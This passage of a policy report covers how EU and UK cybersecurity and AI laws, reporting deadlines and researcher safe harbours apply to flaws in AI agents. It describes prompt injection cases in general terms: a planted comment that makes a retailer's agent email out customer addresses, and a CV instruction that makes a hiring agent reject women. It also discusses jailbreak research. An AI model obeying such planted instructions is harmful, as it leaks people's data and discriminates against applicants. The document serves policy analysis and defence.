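| A smart speaker with an AI assistant | Yes | It is a connected device |
| A customer-service agent that the retailer installs on its own machines | Yes | The vendor supplies software for use |
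| The same agent, hosted by the vendor and reached through a browser | Generally no | It is a standalone hosted service |
| A frontier developer's chatbot app for phones | Yes, probably with the model behind it | The developer designed both, and the app needs the model |
| The same developer's model, rented to the vendor over the internet | Probably not | The vendor did not design the model, and nobody installs it |
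| A model that a volunteer publishes and earns nothing from | No | There is no commercial activity |
| A tool that the retailer writes for its own staff | No | The retailer never supplies it to anyone |
| A medical device that uses AI | No | Separate medical device rules apply |

The same flaw in the same agent can therefore fall inside or outside the Cyber Resilience Act depending on how the vendor delivers the agent. Hosted services can still be regulated under another EU law, the NIS2 directive, which covers cloud providers of medium size and above. But NIS2 regulates how an organisation manages its security, whereas the Act sets requirements for the product the customer receives.

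A deployer can also become a manufacturer without expecting to, because the Act's definition includes anyone who has a product developed and markets it under their own name, even free of charge. If the retailer puts the agent inside its own shopping app, the retailer is probably the manufacturer of that app and has a manufacturer's duties. An integrator takes on the same duties if it sells the assembled system under its own brand, or if it supplies a product after modifying it in a way that affects the product's compliance or intended purpose. In the case of modification, its duties may cover only the part it changed.

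### Duties to find, fix and disclose flaws

Most of the Act's requirements apply from 11 December 2027. From then on, a manufacturer must assess a product's security risks before selling it and design the product accordingly. It must not sell a product with known exploitable vulnerabilities. The default settings must be secure, unless the manufacturer and a business customer have agreed otherwise for a tailor-made product. In the retailer's case, an integrator building a custom system could use this exception to get the client to accept an agent that is allowed to email anyone.

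The Act also requires products to protect "commands, programs and configuration" from manipulation that the user has not authorised. A hidden instruction that makes the retailer's agent send out addresses seems to be such manipulation. Regulators will presumably apply the rule on known exploitable vulnerabilities only to particular attacks that are known to work on a particular product. If they applied it to the general susceptibility of language models to prompt injection, vendors could hardly sell any agents. The Act defines an exploitable vulnerability as one that an adversary could use effectively under practical conditions, so a vendor may be able to comply by limiting what a successful injection can do.

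After the sale, the manufacturer must handle vulnerabilities for at least five years, or for the product's expected life if that is shorter. Each security update must stay available for at least ten years. This could be awkward for an AI vendor whose product relies on a frontier developer's hosted model. If the developer retires the model after two years, the vendor must still support the product, probably by moving it to a model with different weaknesses.

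Every manufacturer must also have a coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy and a single point of contact where users can report flaws. The contact point may not consist only of automated tools, so a vendor can't rely on its chatbot alone to take reports of the chatbot's flaws. The contact point would give the researcher in the retailer's case an address to write to. Under the Act, each manufacturer decides what testing its policy permits.

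Some duties concern the supply chain. A manufacturer must take care when it uses other people's components, including free ones, in its products. If it finds a vulnerability in a component, it must tell the component's maintainer, and if it has written a fix, it must share the code or documentation. The Act also provides for a list of a product's software components, which would help the manufacturer work out whom to tell.

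Manufacturers that break these rules or the reporting rules face fines of up to €15 million or 2.5 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. In the example with invented figures, a realistic prospect of even a €2 million fine would change the vendor's decision about testing, but the prospect would be realistic only if authorities caught the vendor often enough.

### The vendor's first 72 hours

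Reporting duties came into force earlier, on 11 September 2026, and cover products already on the market. A manufacturer must report any actively exploited vulnerability in its product, meaning one that reliable evidence shows a malicious actor has used in a system without the owner's permission. It must also report severe incidents, including events that damage or could damage the product's ability to protect sensitive data or important functions, and events that have let in malicious code or could do so.

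Suppose the vendor supplies the retailer's agent as installed software, so the Act applies. The vendor's engineers work in Dublin, and it has customers in Ireland, France and Germany.

| Time | What happens | What the vendor must do |
|---|---|---|
| Monday, 09:00 | The retailer passes on a complaint about a leaked address | Investigate; the cause could still be something else |
| Monday, 15:00 (hour 0) | An engineer finds the planted comment and the agent's email in the logs | Start the clock, and prepare to inform affected customers |
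| By Tuesday, 15:00 (hour 24) | The team is still working out how the attack succeeded | Send an early warning that lists the countries where it knows the product is on sale |
| By Thursday, 15:00 (hour 72) | The vendor has a temporary workaround | Describe the product, the general nature of the flaw and the attack, and what the vendor and its customers can do; say how sensitive the information is |
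| The following Monday, 15:00 (day 7) | The vendor releases a filter that blocks the attack | Begin the 14 days allowed for the final report |
| Two weeks later (day 21) | The filter is in use | Submit the final report, with the severity and impact of the flaw, details of the fix and anything known about the attacker |

The timetable assumes that nothing counts as a "corrective or mitigating measure" until the filter is ready. If Thursday's workaround qualifies, the final report is due earlier. A vendor that reports a severe incident has longer to finish, with a month from its 72-hour notification to send the last report. It is also unclear when the clock starts, because the Act's definitions don't cover when a company becomes "aware". A regulator might claim that the complaint at nine o'clock made the company aware.

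The vendor files the report through a website run by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, and chooses which national incident response team will receive it first. This should be the team for the country where the vendor mainly makes decisions about its products' security, in this case Ireland. Mondaq's *It's LIVE* (2026) notes that neither the Commission nor ENISA has published criteria for deciding this, and suggests that the deciding location will often be an engineering site rather than the head office. A vendor that picks the wrong team may have to submit again, according to Help Net Security's *ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for actively exploited vulnerabilities* (2026). At launch, the platform worked only in English and did not let companies' software file reports automatically, so someone had to type each one into a form.

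The Irish team forwards the report to its counterparts in France and Germany. ENISA normally receives it at the same time as the Irish team. The vendor must also tell affected customers, and where appropriate all customers, about the flaw and what they can do about it. The Act sets no fixed deadline for this, but if the vendor is slow, the national team may inform customers itself. The integrator's other clients might learn about the risky permission this way if the vendor's notice mentions it.

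A report does not relieve anyone of duties under other laws. The retailer must separately report a breach of personal data within 72 hours under the EU's data protection rules. If the vendor and the retailer describe the event differently, two authorities will have to reconcile the accounts.

The EU also treats reported information differently from the American sharing law, which keeps shared information out of enforcement. Under the Cyber Resilience Act, notifying does not in itself increase a firm's liability, but the national teams must give market surveillance authorities the information they need to enforce the Act. A vendor is in effect reporting to a body that can fine it, so its lawyers will probably review each report closely.

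The reporting duty also largely misses flaws found before an attack. Even if the Act covers Microsoft's Copilot and Salesforce's Agentforce, flaws like those researchers found in them would not count as actively exploited. An integrator that discovers a dangerous permission before any attack would also have little to report to the authorities. From December 2027, though, it would have to fix the problem if it counts as a manufacturer.

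ENISA does not appear to have published figures on the number or quality of reports received since September. The Commission's assessment of how well the platform works and ENISA's first report on trends are both due by 11 September 2028. Until then, arguments about whether the duty works will rest mostly on its design.

### What the AI Act asks of providers and deployers

The EU's AI Act, also from 2024, assigns duties mainly according to what a system is for. Its strictest general rules apply to "high-risk" systems, such as those used for hiring, credit decisions, policing or running critical infrastructure, and those that serve as safety components in products such as machinery. A retailer's agent would fall under these rules if it screened job applicants, but not if it only handled returns.

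Article 15 of the AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to make it resilient to attackers who try to change its behaviour or output. It names data poisoning, tampering with pre-trained components, deceptive inputs and attacks on confidentiality. The provider must also report serious incidents to a national authority. These include deaths, serious damage to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. The general deadline is 15 days after the provider becomes aware of the incident, but it is 10 days for a death and two days for a widespread infringement or serious disruption of critical infrastructure.

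Deployers of high-risk systems must follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor how it works and keep any logs they control for at least six months. If a deployer has reason to think that the system presents a risk, it must inform the provider and the authority and stop using the system. If it identifies a serious incident, it must immediately tell the provider, then the importer or distributor and the authority. A reporting duty like this could get information from a retailer that would rather avoid the publicity.

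The AI Act divides responsibility along the supply chain, and that responsibility can shift from one company to another. A deployer or integrator becomes the provider of a high-risk system if it puts its own name on the system, substantially modifies it, or changes the purpose of an ordinary system so that it becomes high-risk. The original provider must then cooperate and supply the necessary information. Companies that supply tools or components for a high-risk system must also agree in writing with its provider on the information and technical access the provider needs. Those that supply them under a free and open-source licence are exempt from this last duty, except for general-purpose models.

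The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to give companies that build on their models documentation of what the models can and cannot do. Developers of the most capable models, which the Act describes as posing "systemic risk", must also test them against attack, protect the models and their physical infrastructure, and report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office without undue delay. The Act presumes that a model is in this group if its training used more than 10^25 computing operations. These rules have applied since August 2025.

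The AI Act's rules for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026, or from August 2027 for AI in products covered by existing EU safety laws. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July 2026 and postponed these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The duty to report serious incidents applies only to high-risk systems, so in practice it is probably postponed too. For the hiring agent, the AI Act's security rules will now apply nine days before the main part of the Cyber Resilience Act does.

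The AI Act and the Cyber Resilience Act both apply to a high-risk AI system that is also a product with digital elements. Under Article 12 of the Cyber Resilience Act, such a product satisfies the AI Act's cybersecurity rule if it meets the Cyber Resilience Act's security requirements and its official declaration shows the protection the AI Act requires. The manufacturer can use one set of technical documents for both laws, but must still meet the AI Act's separate requirements on accuracy and robustness.

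Article 12 keeps the reporting duties separate. Suppose an applicant hides an instruction in a CV, and a hiring agent that the employer has installed obeys it and rejects every woman on the list. The vendor must warn the national incident response team within 24 hours that someone has exploited a flaw in its product. Once the high-risk rules apply, the vendor would also have 15 days to report the case to the AI authority as a serious incident, because discriminatory hiring breaches a fundamental right. Both reports cover the same event, but the response team wants to stop the next attack and the AI authority wants to know what happened to the applicants.

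### The UK's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill

The British government has chosen to regulate essential services and their important suppliers and to leave most other companies with voluntary guidance on AI security. It introduced the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill on 12 November 2025. The House of Commons considered the Lords' amendments on 24 November 2026. Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026) reported that the Bill was due back in the Lords on 7 December.

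Existing rules cover energy, transport, health, drinking water and digital infrastructure, along with online marketplaces, search engines and cloud services. Mondaq's *Data And Cyber School* explains that the Bill would add some medium and large managed service providers, which run computer systems for other companies, and data centres with a capacity of at least one megawatt. Regulators could also designate a supplier as critical if its failure would seriously disrupt the economy or society. The minister defended the Bill's narrow scope in the Commons debate, reproduced by Westminster Brief, saying "We regulate only where we must".

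An ordinary retailer would therefore have no duties under the Bill. The integrator that installs its AI agent might have duties if it is large enough and continues to manage the agent afterwards. The vendor might also have duties if it counts as a cloud provider, in which case British rules could cover hosted agents, which mostly fall outside the Cyber Resilience Act.

Companies that the Bill covers would have to send the regulator and the National Cyber Security Centre a first notice within 24 hours of learning of a significant incident and a fuller report within 72 hours. After the full report, digital and managed service providers and data centre operators would have to identify and inform customers who have probably suffered harm. The Bill would also require reports of significant incidents that compromise a system's security without interrupting the service. The agent's leak is an example,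 because the agent kept answering customers throughout.

Late in the Bill's progress, in October 2026, the government announced that it would consider strengthening the Bill against AI-related risks and would look at how companies could identify and report near misses (HSF Kramer, *Cyber Monthly Wrap-up (UK, EMEA And The US)*, 2026). According to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*, the government tabled an amendment on 19 October to help it learn how AI security incidents happen and prevent them from recurring. Later regulations would set out the details after consultation with industry, so it is not yet known which AI companies would have to report, or what they would have to report.

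### The cost to small firms and open-source projects

A 24-hour reporting deadline costs a small vendor proportionately more than a large one. Microsoft has staff on duty every night, but a vendor with 15 employees must arrange for somebody to notice an attack on a Saturday, decide whether it is reportable and fill in the form by Sunday. If the expense drives small vendors out of the market, customers will depend on fewer products, and a flaw in one of them will affect more businesses.

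The Cyber Resilience Act makes some allowance for this. Micro and small enterprises, which the EU defines as having fewer than 50 employees, face no fine for missing the 24-hour deadline but can still be fined for missing the 72-hour one. National incident response teams must offer them help with reporting. Mondaq's *Countdown To Compliance* (2026) adds that makers of ordinary products can assess their own compliance without hiring an outside body, and that small firms can get training and testing support. It also reported in October 2026 that the technical standards meant to support these assessments were not yet available, so vendors have had to start preparing without them.

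Small firms may not know about the duties. In February 2026, seven months before reporting began, ENISA launched a survey of their awareness of the Act, according to a Commission email circulated by the Eclipse Foundation (2026). A vendor that has never heard of the law will report nothing and pay nothing until something goes wrong. Legal duties would then have the same weakness that their supporters see in voluntary schemes, except that customers and insurers can point to a legal requirement when they ask such a vendor about its security.

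The Act burdens open-source projects less than the objection suggests. It doesn't apply to people who contribute code to a project they are not responsible for, or to software that its makers don't earn money from. Foundations and other organisations that give such projects sustained support count as "stewards", which must have a security policy and cooperate with authorities but face no fines. ENISA's *CRA Single Reporting Platform Factsheet* (2026) says that stewards must also report exploited vulnerabilities to the extent that they take part in developing the product. According to Help Net Security, that duty begins on 11 December 2027.

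The maintainer of the library in the retailer's agent probably has no legal duties, but benefits from the duty on vendors who find flaws in the library to report them to the maintainer and share any fix they have written. However, the Act doesn't pay the maintainer to read the reports, and 50 vendors may each report the same flaw. The Act lets the Commission set up voluntary security attestations for open-source software, which might reduce the questions maintainers get from vendors, though somebody would have to do the assessment.

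### Unpatched flaws in official hands

Under the Cyber Resilience Act, a vendor may have to describe a flaw to the authorities before it has a fix. The description goes to a national team, then to teams in other countries, and to ENISA. Each recipient increases the chance of a leak, and a collection of unpatched flaws in widely used products would be worth stealing. Governments also run intelligence agencies that use such flaws, and the Act's reporting articles do not expressly forbid a state to exploit what it learns.

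Supporters reply that the duty applies only to vulnerabilities that attackers are already exploiting. By then the flaw is no longer fully secret, and other customers are in danger while they remain unaware of it. The early warning needs little technical detail, and the 72-hour notification has to describe only the general nature of the flaw, so a vendor could comply without sending a working copy of the attack.

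National teams can also delay sharing a report on justified security grounds, for example while a coordinated disclosure is under way. The European Commission adopted detailed rules on such delays on 11 December 2025. In the most sensitive cases, ENISA at first receives only general information. The British government's October plans would restrict international sharing of information to the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the Five Eyes intelligence allies, according to Telecompaper.

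These limits address much of the concern about unnecessary copies, but at least one national team always receives the report, and the vendor has to trust that team's security and its independence from the country's intelligence services. The exposure may also last longer with AI products. A vendor can usually patch ordinary code, but it may only be able to filter the known wordings of a prompt injection, so a description of how the attack works could remain useful to an attacker long after the vendor has filed its final report.

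### Duties written before agents were common

The EU drafted its laws when most AI products generated text or predictions and did not act on their own. Critics can argue that detailed duties lock in the assumptions of their time. The EU's decision to postpone its high-risk rules also shows that governments may struggle to apply such duties on schedule.

The Cyber Resilience Act has aged better than one might expect because its definitions describe effects rather than technologies. An agent's accidental deletion of a company's records could count as a severe incident, even with no attacker, if the error shows that the product cannot protect important data. The American information-sharing law probably doesn't cover that case. An agent's tendency to follow hidden instructions also fits the Cyber Resilience Act's definition of a vulnerability, which includes any weakness or susceptibility that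 a cyber threat can exploit.

The Act works less well when an agent harms somebody outside the chain. A manufacturer must inform the users of its product, but a company whose network the agent has entered isn't one of them. The idea of a finished product also fits agents poorly, because the retailer's agent may be safe when the vendor sells it, become dangerous when the integrator connects it to an email account, and change again when the frontier developer updates the model. Each firm could say its own part met the requirements.

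Lawmakers could deal with this by writing broad duties and leaving the detail to regulations, as the British government proposes for AI incidents. Ministers could then add a duty to report agent break-ins without another Act. But vendors would not know what to prepare for until the regulations were written, and Parliament would have less say over them than over the Bill.

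## The case for protecting outside researchers

Companies can share or report only the flaws they know about, and outsiders found several of those described so far, including the ones at Salesforce and Clearview AI. Frontier developers with large security teams rely on outsiders too. Between April 2023 and March 2026, OpenAI rewarded reports of 409 vulnerabilities in its products, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Expands Bug Bounty to Cover AI Abuse and 'Safety' Concerns*.

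*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) explains why outsiders notice things that a company's own testers miss. (Red teaming means testing a system by behaving as an attacker would.) A company's safety team may be too small and too uniform to represent all the people who use its products. Outside researchers have got past models' safeguards by writing in languages with little training text, and by retraining a model through the company's own paid service. They also have no product to protect, so they have less reason to play down what they find.

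Outside researchers might be put off by not knowing how a company will respond to their tests. In the retailer's case, suppose a customer who works in security suspects that the agent would obey an instruction hidden in the returns form. She can find out only by planting one, and if it works, she has done much the same thing as the attacker. Supporters of researcher protection want her to know before she starts whether the retailer would thank her or call the police.

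### Hacking law, copyright law and terms of service

The retailer or its suppliers might invoke three kinds of rule against her.

| Rule | What it forbids | Who can act on it |
|---|---|---|
| Computer-misuse law, such as the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) | Entering a computer without permission, going beyond the permission given, or damaging the computer | Prosecutors, and the company through a lawsuit |
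| Copyright law on bypassing protections, such as section 1201 of the US Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) | Getting round a technical lock that controls access to a copyrighted work, which can include software | The company, and prosecutors if the person acted wilfully and for money |
| Terms of service | Whatever the company lists, often including attempts to defeat a model's safeguards | The company, by closing the account or suing |

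A researcher who enters the vendor's server with a stolen password plainly risks breaking computer-misuse law, but one who types questions into a public chatbot probably doesn't, because the company invites everyone to use it. *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* (Musser, Lohn and colleagues, 2023) notes that many attacks on AI systems may not require unauthorised access. But the CFAA also prohibits damaging a computer without authorisation, and defines damage as any impairment to the integrity or availability of data, a program, a system or information. A prosecutor could argue that the planted instruction caused such an impairment when it made the agent misuse customer records.

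Terms of service restrict tests of a model's behaviour much more than either law does. In 2024, Longpre and colleagues found that the terms of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and other companies prohibited many common research techniques, including jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to ignore its maker's rules. A researcher who checks whether a chatbot will write hate speech may break no law, but she could lose the account she needs for the rest of her work.

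### Evidence that researchers hold back

The 2024 paper draws on its 23 authors' own experience, informal conversations with colleagues and a comparison of seven AI companies' policies. The authors knew of accounts suspended during public-interest research at OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney, but withheld most of the details to protect the researchers' anonymity.

They do describe one case. The artist Reid Southen, one of the authors, tested whether Midjourney's image generator copied existing work. Midjourney repeatedly suspended his account without warning or explanation. Suspensions without refunds can quickly cost a researcher hundreds of dollars, and opening a new account is difficult when a company bans the researcher's email address and credit card. Only three of the seven companies appeared to have an appeals process for suspensions.

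Longpre and colleagues report that some researchers responded by studying milder problems or by sharing their results with only a few close contacts. Much of the research focused on models from OpenAI and Meta. Anyone could download Meta's Llama models and test them on their own computer without risking a suspended account. Models from other companies therefore probably received less outside scrutiny, whether or not they were safer.

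This is good evidence that companies suspended researchers, but it doesn't show how often. The authors wanted the protection they were proposing. They acknowledge that their sample leaves out people who had given up on such research or never started, so more people may have been deterred than their account suggests. Their evidence of lawsuits is weaker. The closest AI example is OpenAI's allegation, in response to a copyright suit by the *New York Times*, that the newspaper's tests of its model amounted to hacking. The company policies they compared date from the time of GPT-4 and Claude 2, and some have changed since.

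### A promise not to sue and a promise of access

The 2024 paper asks companies for two commitments. The first is a legal safe harbour, in which a company promises not to sue good-faith researchers who follow its disclosure policy. The company also agrees to treat their work as authorised under the CFAA, make no DMCA claim against them and waive any conflicting terms of service. If somebody else sues them, the company makes it known that they acted in good faith.

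A company could keep all of those promises and still close the researcher's account, so the paper also proposes a "technical safe harbour", under which the company makes all reasonable efforts not to penalise accounts used for good-faith research. This protection matters more for AI than for software that people install, because a researcher can't test a hosted model without access to it.

A company can't easily tell a researcher's account from an attacker's, since both may send the same prompts. Longpre and colleagues suggest two ways of dealing with this:

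- **Approval in advance.** Universities or non-profit organisations decide who may do the research and give them access through traceable keys. The organisation is responsible for any misuse of its keys. The University of Michigan has played a similar part in giving researchers access to Meta's social media data.
- **Review afterwards.** The company suspends accounts as usual, but it must explain its decisions, hear appeals and restore the accounts of good-faith researchers.

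Approving researchers in advance lets them work without interruption, but a company could approve only a few friendly partners, as the paper acknowledges. Review afterwards is open to anyone, though a researcher might wait weeks for an answer while the model she was testing changes.

Even the technical safe harbour only protects access a researcher already has. It doesn't entitle her to free use, access to the model's internal workings or a version that stays the same until she finishes. The paper treats those as further steps.

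Someone also has to decide whether a researcher acted in good faith. When the paper appeared, Meta and Anthropic reserved "final and sole discretion" to make that decision themselves. A promise on those terms offers little reassurance to a researcher whose findings will embarrass the company, and the paper treats removing that discretion as the most important condition of a legal safe harbour.

In return, researchers must test only the systems the policy covers, report flaws promptly, and keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days. If they come across other people's data, they must stop, report it and delete their copies. The retailer's customer could prove the flaw without exposing anyone else's data by opening two accounts of her own and planting an instruction for the agent to send one account's address to the other.

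Longpre and a wider group of specialists in software security, AI, law and policy wrote *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), which proposes a standard form for reporting AI flaws, with shared rules of engagement for researchers, so that companies can reproduce and rank reports more easily. The paper also calls for developers to accept reports about a broad range of flaws, and proposes a system for routing each report to every party the flaw might affect.

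With that routing, the retailer's customer wouldn't need to know who built the agent. She could file one report, and a coordinator would pass it to the vendor, the integrator and the frontier developer. The coordinator could also send it to other developers, because a wording that defeats one model often works on others. Sharing the report more widely raises the risk of a leak. The proposal also depends on somebody paying for the coordinator and on companies agreeing to act on the reports they receive.

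### What governments have done

In May 2022 the US Justice Department announced that federal prosecutors should not charge people under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act for good-faith security research. The policy protects people who access a computer solely to test, investigate or correct "a security flaw or vulnerability", provided they try to avoid harm and use what they learn mainly to improve security or safety.

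The policy covers break-ins to computers, and tests of a model's behaviour only when they concern security. It therefore covers the customer who plants an instruction to see whether the agent leaks addresses, but not somebody who checks whether the same agent refuses more refunds to people with foreign names. Longpre and colleagues had to widen the department's definition to include that second kind of research. The second researcher is still in little danger of prosecution for hacking, since she only uses the agent as any customer might.

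A charging policy also doesn't bind state prosecutors or prevent a company from suing, and a later administration could withdraw it. Some tests carry a separate legal risk because in some places it is a crime to knowingly get a model to produce certain images, even to check its safeguards. Longpre and colleagues recommend that governments issue clear guidelines for such tests, and note that guaranteeing protection from criminal charges may require legislation.

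In 2024 the US Copyright Office considered whether to exempt research into the trustworthiness of AI systems, including bias, from section 1201. The office reviews requests for exemptions every three years, and security research already had one. The Hacking Policy Council, which campaigns for legal protection of security research, and a group of academics supported the new exemption. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration, part of the Commerce Department, also supported it, according to Law360's *AI Researchers Lose Bid For DMCA Anti-Hacking Carveout*. Shira Perlmutter, who headed the Copyright Office, recommended against it, and the final rule left it out.

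Her reasons were more favourable to researchers than the result. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024) examines the three kinds of protection that researchers said they had to get round:

- **Accounts.** A banned researcher who opens a new account still logs in with a valid password. She may breach the terms of service, but most of the federal trial courts that have considered the question hold that using valid credentials doesn't count as bypassing a lock.
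- **Rate limits.** These restrict how fast a user can send requests. A researcher who spaces out her requests is closer to complying with the limit than to evading it.
- **Safeguards on the model's answers.** Filters, hidden standing instructions and safety training don't control access to a copyrighted work, because an almost endless variety of prompts gets through them anyway. Jailbreak prompts therefore don't appear to break section 1201.

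The Copyright Office concluded that an exemption wouldn't help because the prohibition it would remove didn't apply. It found that the obstacle for researchers is that companies control the platforms and can exclude them. It quoted the 2024 safe harbour paper's remark that legal protection does not prevent account suspensions. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A partial win for AI red teaming from the Copyright Office* welcomed the reasoning because researchers can now cite it if a company threatens them with legal action under section 1201.

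The U.S. Copyright Office largely removed the copyright worry for tests of model behaviour, even though it refused the exemption. It gave no such assurance to anyone who hacks the login system itself. It based its reasoning on the evidence it had in 2024, and a court could disagree. Perlmutter suggested that legislators or another agency might be better placed to address the wider problem. The next round has begun, with petitions due by 24 August 2026, and any exemptions the Office renews would run from October 2027 to October 2030.

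Britain's Computer Misuse Act of 1990 makes it an offence to access a computer knowing that you aren't authorised to, and Parliament passed it without a defence for good-faith research. Security companies have campaigned for one for years. In December 2025 the security minister, Dan Jarvis, said the government was looking at a statutory defence for researchers who find and report vulnerabilities within set safeguards. This would mainly help people who probe computers for ways in. People who test what a public chatbot will say usually have permission to use it, so they would gain little, and the defence wouldn't restore their accounts if the company closed them.

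In their July 2026 guidance, CISA and its partner agencies instead ask suppliers to authorise research themselves. The guidance includes a sample safe harbour that commits a supplier to treat good-faith research as authorised and to make that known if a third party sues. The agencies advise suppliers to allow the widest possible testing, because attackers won't respect arbitrary limits. They also advise against excluding researchers by age or nationality, and against blanket non-disclosure agreements.

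The guidance never mentions AI. It defines a vulnerability as an exploitable weakness in software, hardware or configuration. That probably covers an agent that leaks records when it reads a planted instruction, but not a chatbot that gives biased answers. Its list of suggested prohibitions would also hinder AI testing if a supplier copied it unchanged. The list includes repeatedly accessing a system, but a tester may need a hundred attempts to find out how often an attack works, because a model can respond differently to the same words each time. It also includes copying data, but the copied data may be the only proof of a leak.

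All of this is advice, though a binding directive requires US federal civilian agencies to publish disclosure policies. Neither that directive nor the Cyber Resilience Act specifies how much testing of model behaviour a policy must allow.

### Company safe harbours and bounties in 2026

Private companies have gone further than governments in protecting research on AI behaviour. In January 2026 HackerOne, which runs vulnerability reporting programmes for other organisations, published a safe harbour for AI research. Help Net Security's *HackerOne extends Safe Harbor protections to AI testing* (2026) reports that organisations adopting it promise not to take legal action against researchers, to grant them limited exemptions from terms of service and to support them if third parties bring claims. The new safe harbour complements HackerOne's 2022 version for conventional security research.

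The new safe harbour applies only to systems that the adopting organisation owns or controls. If the retailer adopted it, the retailer couldn't sue the customer for testing the agent in good faith, but the frontier developer whose model runs inside the agent would have made no such commitment to her. If the developer saw a suspicious prompt coming through the vendor's account, it might restrict that account. This would harm the vendor and perhaps make it less welcoming to the next researcher. A safe harbour for a product built from several suppliers' components therefore works best when the suppliers' contracts also permit the testing.

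OpenAI has widened its legal protections for outside researchers. The 2023 version of its *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy* already treated research that followed the policy's rules as authorised under the CFAA, and waived conflicting terms of service and any claim under the DMCA. After reading an early draft of the 2024 paper, the company extended the policy to cover research on model vulnerabilities and academic research on model safety, although Longpre and colleagues thought the scope was still somewhat unclear. The change suggests that at least one company was willing to broaden legal protection when researchers asked for it.

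In March 2026 OpenAI also began paying for reports of safety problems that don't qualify as security vulnerabilities. ITPro's *OpenAI is cracking down on AI misuse* lists prompt injection by third parties, data theft through agents and harmful actions by agents among the problems covered. The behaviour must be reproducible at least half the time. That threshold saves OpenAI from investigating flukes, but it would exclude some serious attacks. An instruction that fools the retailer's agent one time in ten would still leak addresses about 20 times if the attacker submitted the form 200 times.

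OpenAI's public bounty programme excludes jailbreaks, though researchers can apply to join the private campaigns it periodically runs on particular dangers, such as biological risks. A bounty determines which reports earn money, whereas a safe harbour protects researchers from being penalised for their tests. A researcher whose test falls outside the bounty needs to know whether the company might suspend her account as well as refuse to pay her.

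### Cover for malicious users

Longpre and colleagues argue that a legal safe harbour would not protect an attacker who stole records just because he claimed to be doing research, because protection depends on conduct, whoever the person is, and a court can examine that conduct afterwards. Somebody who copied thousands of addresses and never reported the flaw would not qualify, so the company could still sue and prosecutors could still bring charges.

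That answer works for lawsuits, which come after the event, but less well for access. If a company has to let through requests for help with a biological weapon because the account might belong to a researcher, a real attacker could get that help long before anybody reviews the case. An attacker could also steal an approved researcher's login. Approval in advance makes more sense for tests like these, and OpenAI's private campaigns already work roughly this way. Appeals after a suspension should be enough for the retailer's agent, because the worst likely result is a leak that the retailer can stop by switching the agent off.

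### Publication of dangerous details

Published reports can help attackers as well as defenders, but large companies are shortening the embargo that normally precedes publication. Under *Expanding Transparency*, Google will automatically publish reports submitted from 1 December 2026 that earn $10,000 or more, at least 30 days after the fix. Starting with flaws it reports from January 2027, Anthropic will give other companies 30 days instead of 90 to fix serious flaws found by its models. The company's reason, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic Cuts Disclosure Deadline to 30 Days For Serious Bugs*, is that another AI model is increasingly likely to find the same flaw. Keeping a flaw secret therefore delays attackers for less time than it used to.

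These policies suit flaws that somebody can patch. Musser and colleagues point out that repairing a model can require expensive retraining, or may not be feasible, so a published jailbreak could keep working as long as the model stays in use. Researchers can reduce the danger by describing the type of attack publicly and giving the working prompts only to those who can act on them.

A company shouldn't be able to keep a report secret indefinitely by saying that it has no fix. OpenAI's 2023 policy required researchers to keep their findings confidential until its security team authorised release, which it aimed to do within 90 days. A researcher who published without permission would have broken the rules her protection depended on. A fixed publication date would protect the public better than an open-ended company veto, provided that a coordinator independent of the company could make a narrow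 exception for the most dangerous details.

### Whether hacking law needs to change for AI

Musser and colleagues report the 2022 CSET workshop's recommendation that anti-hacking laws did not yet need to be amended to deal specifically with attacks on AI systems. This can look like evidence against new protections. The participants included legal specialists, industry security staff and government officials.

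The recommendation addressed proposals to punish more people. The report warns that a new offence of "AI hacking" could easily be too broad, a long-standing problem with the CFAA, and notes that other laws probably cover malicious attacks already. It advises waiting to see how courts apply the existing law. It also acknowledges that the CFAA has worried good-faith researchers, and says that companies can reduce the risk by authorising tests through disclosure programmes. None of this conflicts with a legal safe harbour. The advice to wait also carries less weight now, because the workshop took place before ChatGPT was released and before businesses were connecting agents to their email and customer records.

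The workshop's caution does support one limit on legal reform, which is that changing hacking law would still leave companies free to close researchers' accounts. The change would help researchers who enter computers, and it might settle whether planting an instruction counts as damage. A government could do more about account closures as a customer. In 2023 the US Office of Management and Budget proposed encouraging federal agencies to consider requiring external red teaming in their contracts for generative AI. Such a contract could also require the vendor to keep researchers' accounts open during testing, and to get the same promise from the developer of the model inside the product.

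## The case for coordination run by industry

Companies and volunteers already coordinate some security work without a government body in charge, and supporters of industry-run coordination want to build on such arrangements. For example, when an open-source project has fixed a serious flaw, its maintainers can tell a private mailing list of the organisations that package Linux and similar systems. Those organisations then prepare and test their own updates before the flaw becomes public. *Re: Some Changes to GNOME Security Tracking* (2026), a message from Oracle engineer Alan Coopersmith to other developers, describes this process.

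Supporters of industry-run coordination argue that people who already work together can act faster than an agency. Cybersecurity Dive reports that attackers can now use AI to turn a newly discovered vulnerability into a working attack within minutes, and that in March the security firm Mandiant found that patches arrived an average of seven days after such attacks. If the flaw is in a library inside a retailer's AI agent, an engineer who knows the library's maintainer can send her a tested fix the same afternoon, while an agency would first have to find out whose code it was.

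Maintainers also have to trust whoever receives details of an unpatched flaw. Katie Moussouris, a specialist in vulnerability disclosure who runs Luta Security, told Cybersecurity Dive that coordination "succeeds or fails on trust". She doubted that the US Treasury, which leads Gold Eagle, had earned that trust. But the trusted bodies she named, CISA and CERT/CC, both depend on federal money. Her argument supports using familiar coordinators over new ones, and most of the private schemes are as new as Gold Eagle.

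### Existing centres and a restored CISA

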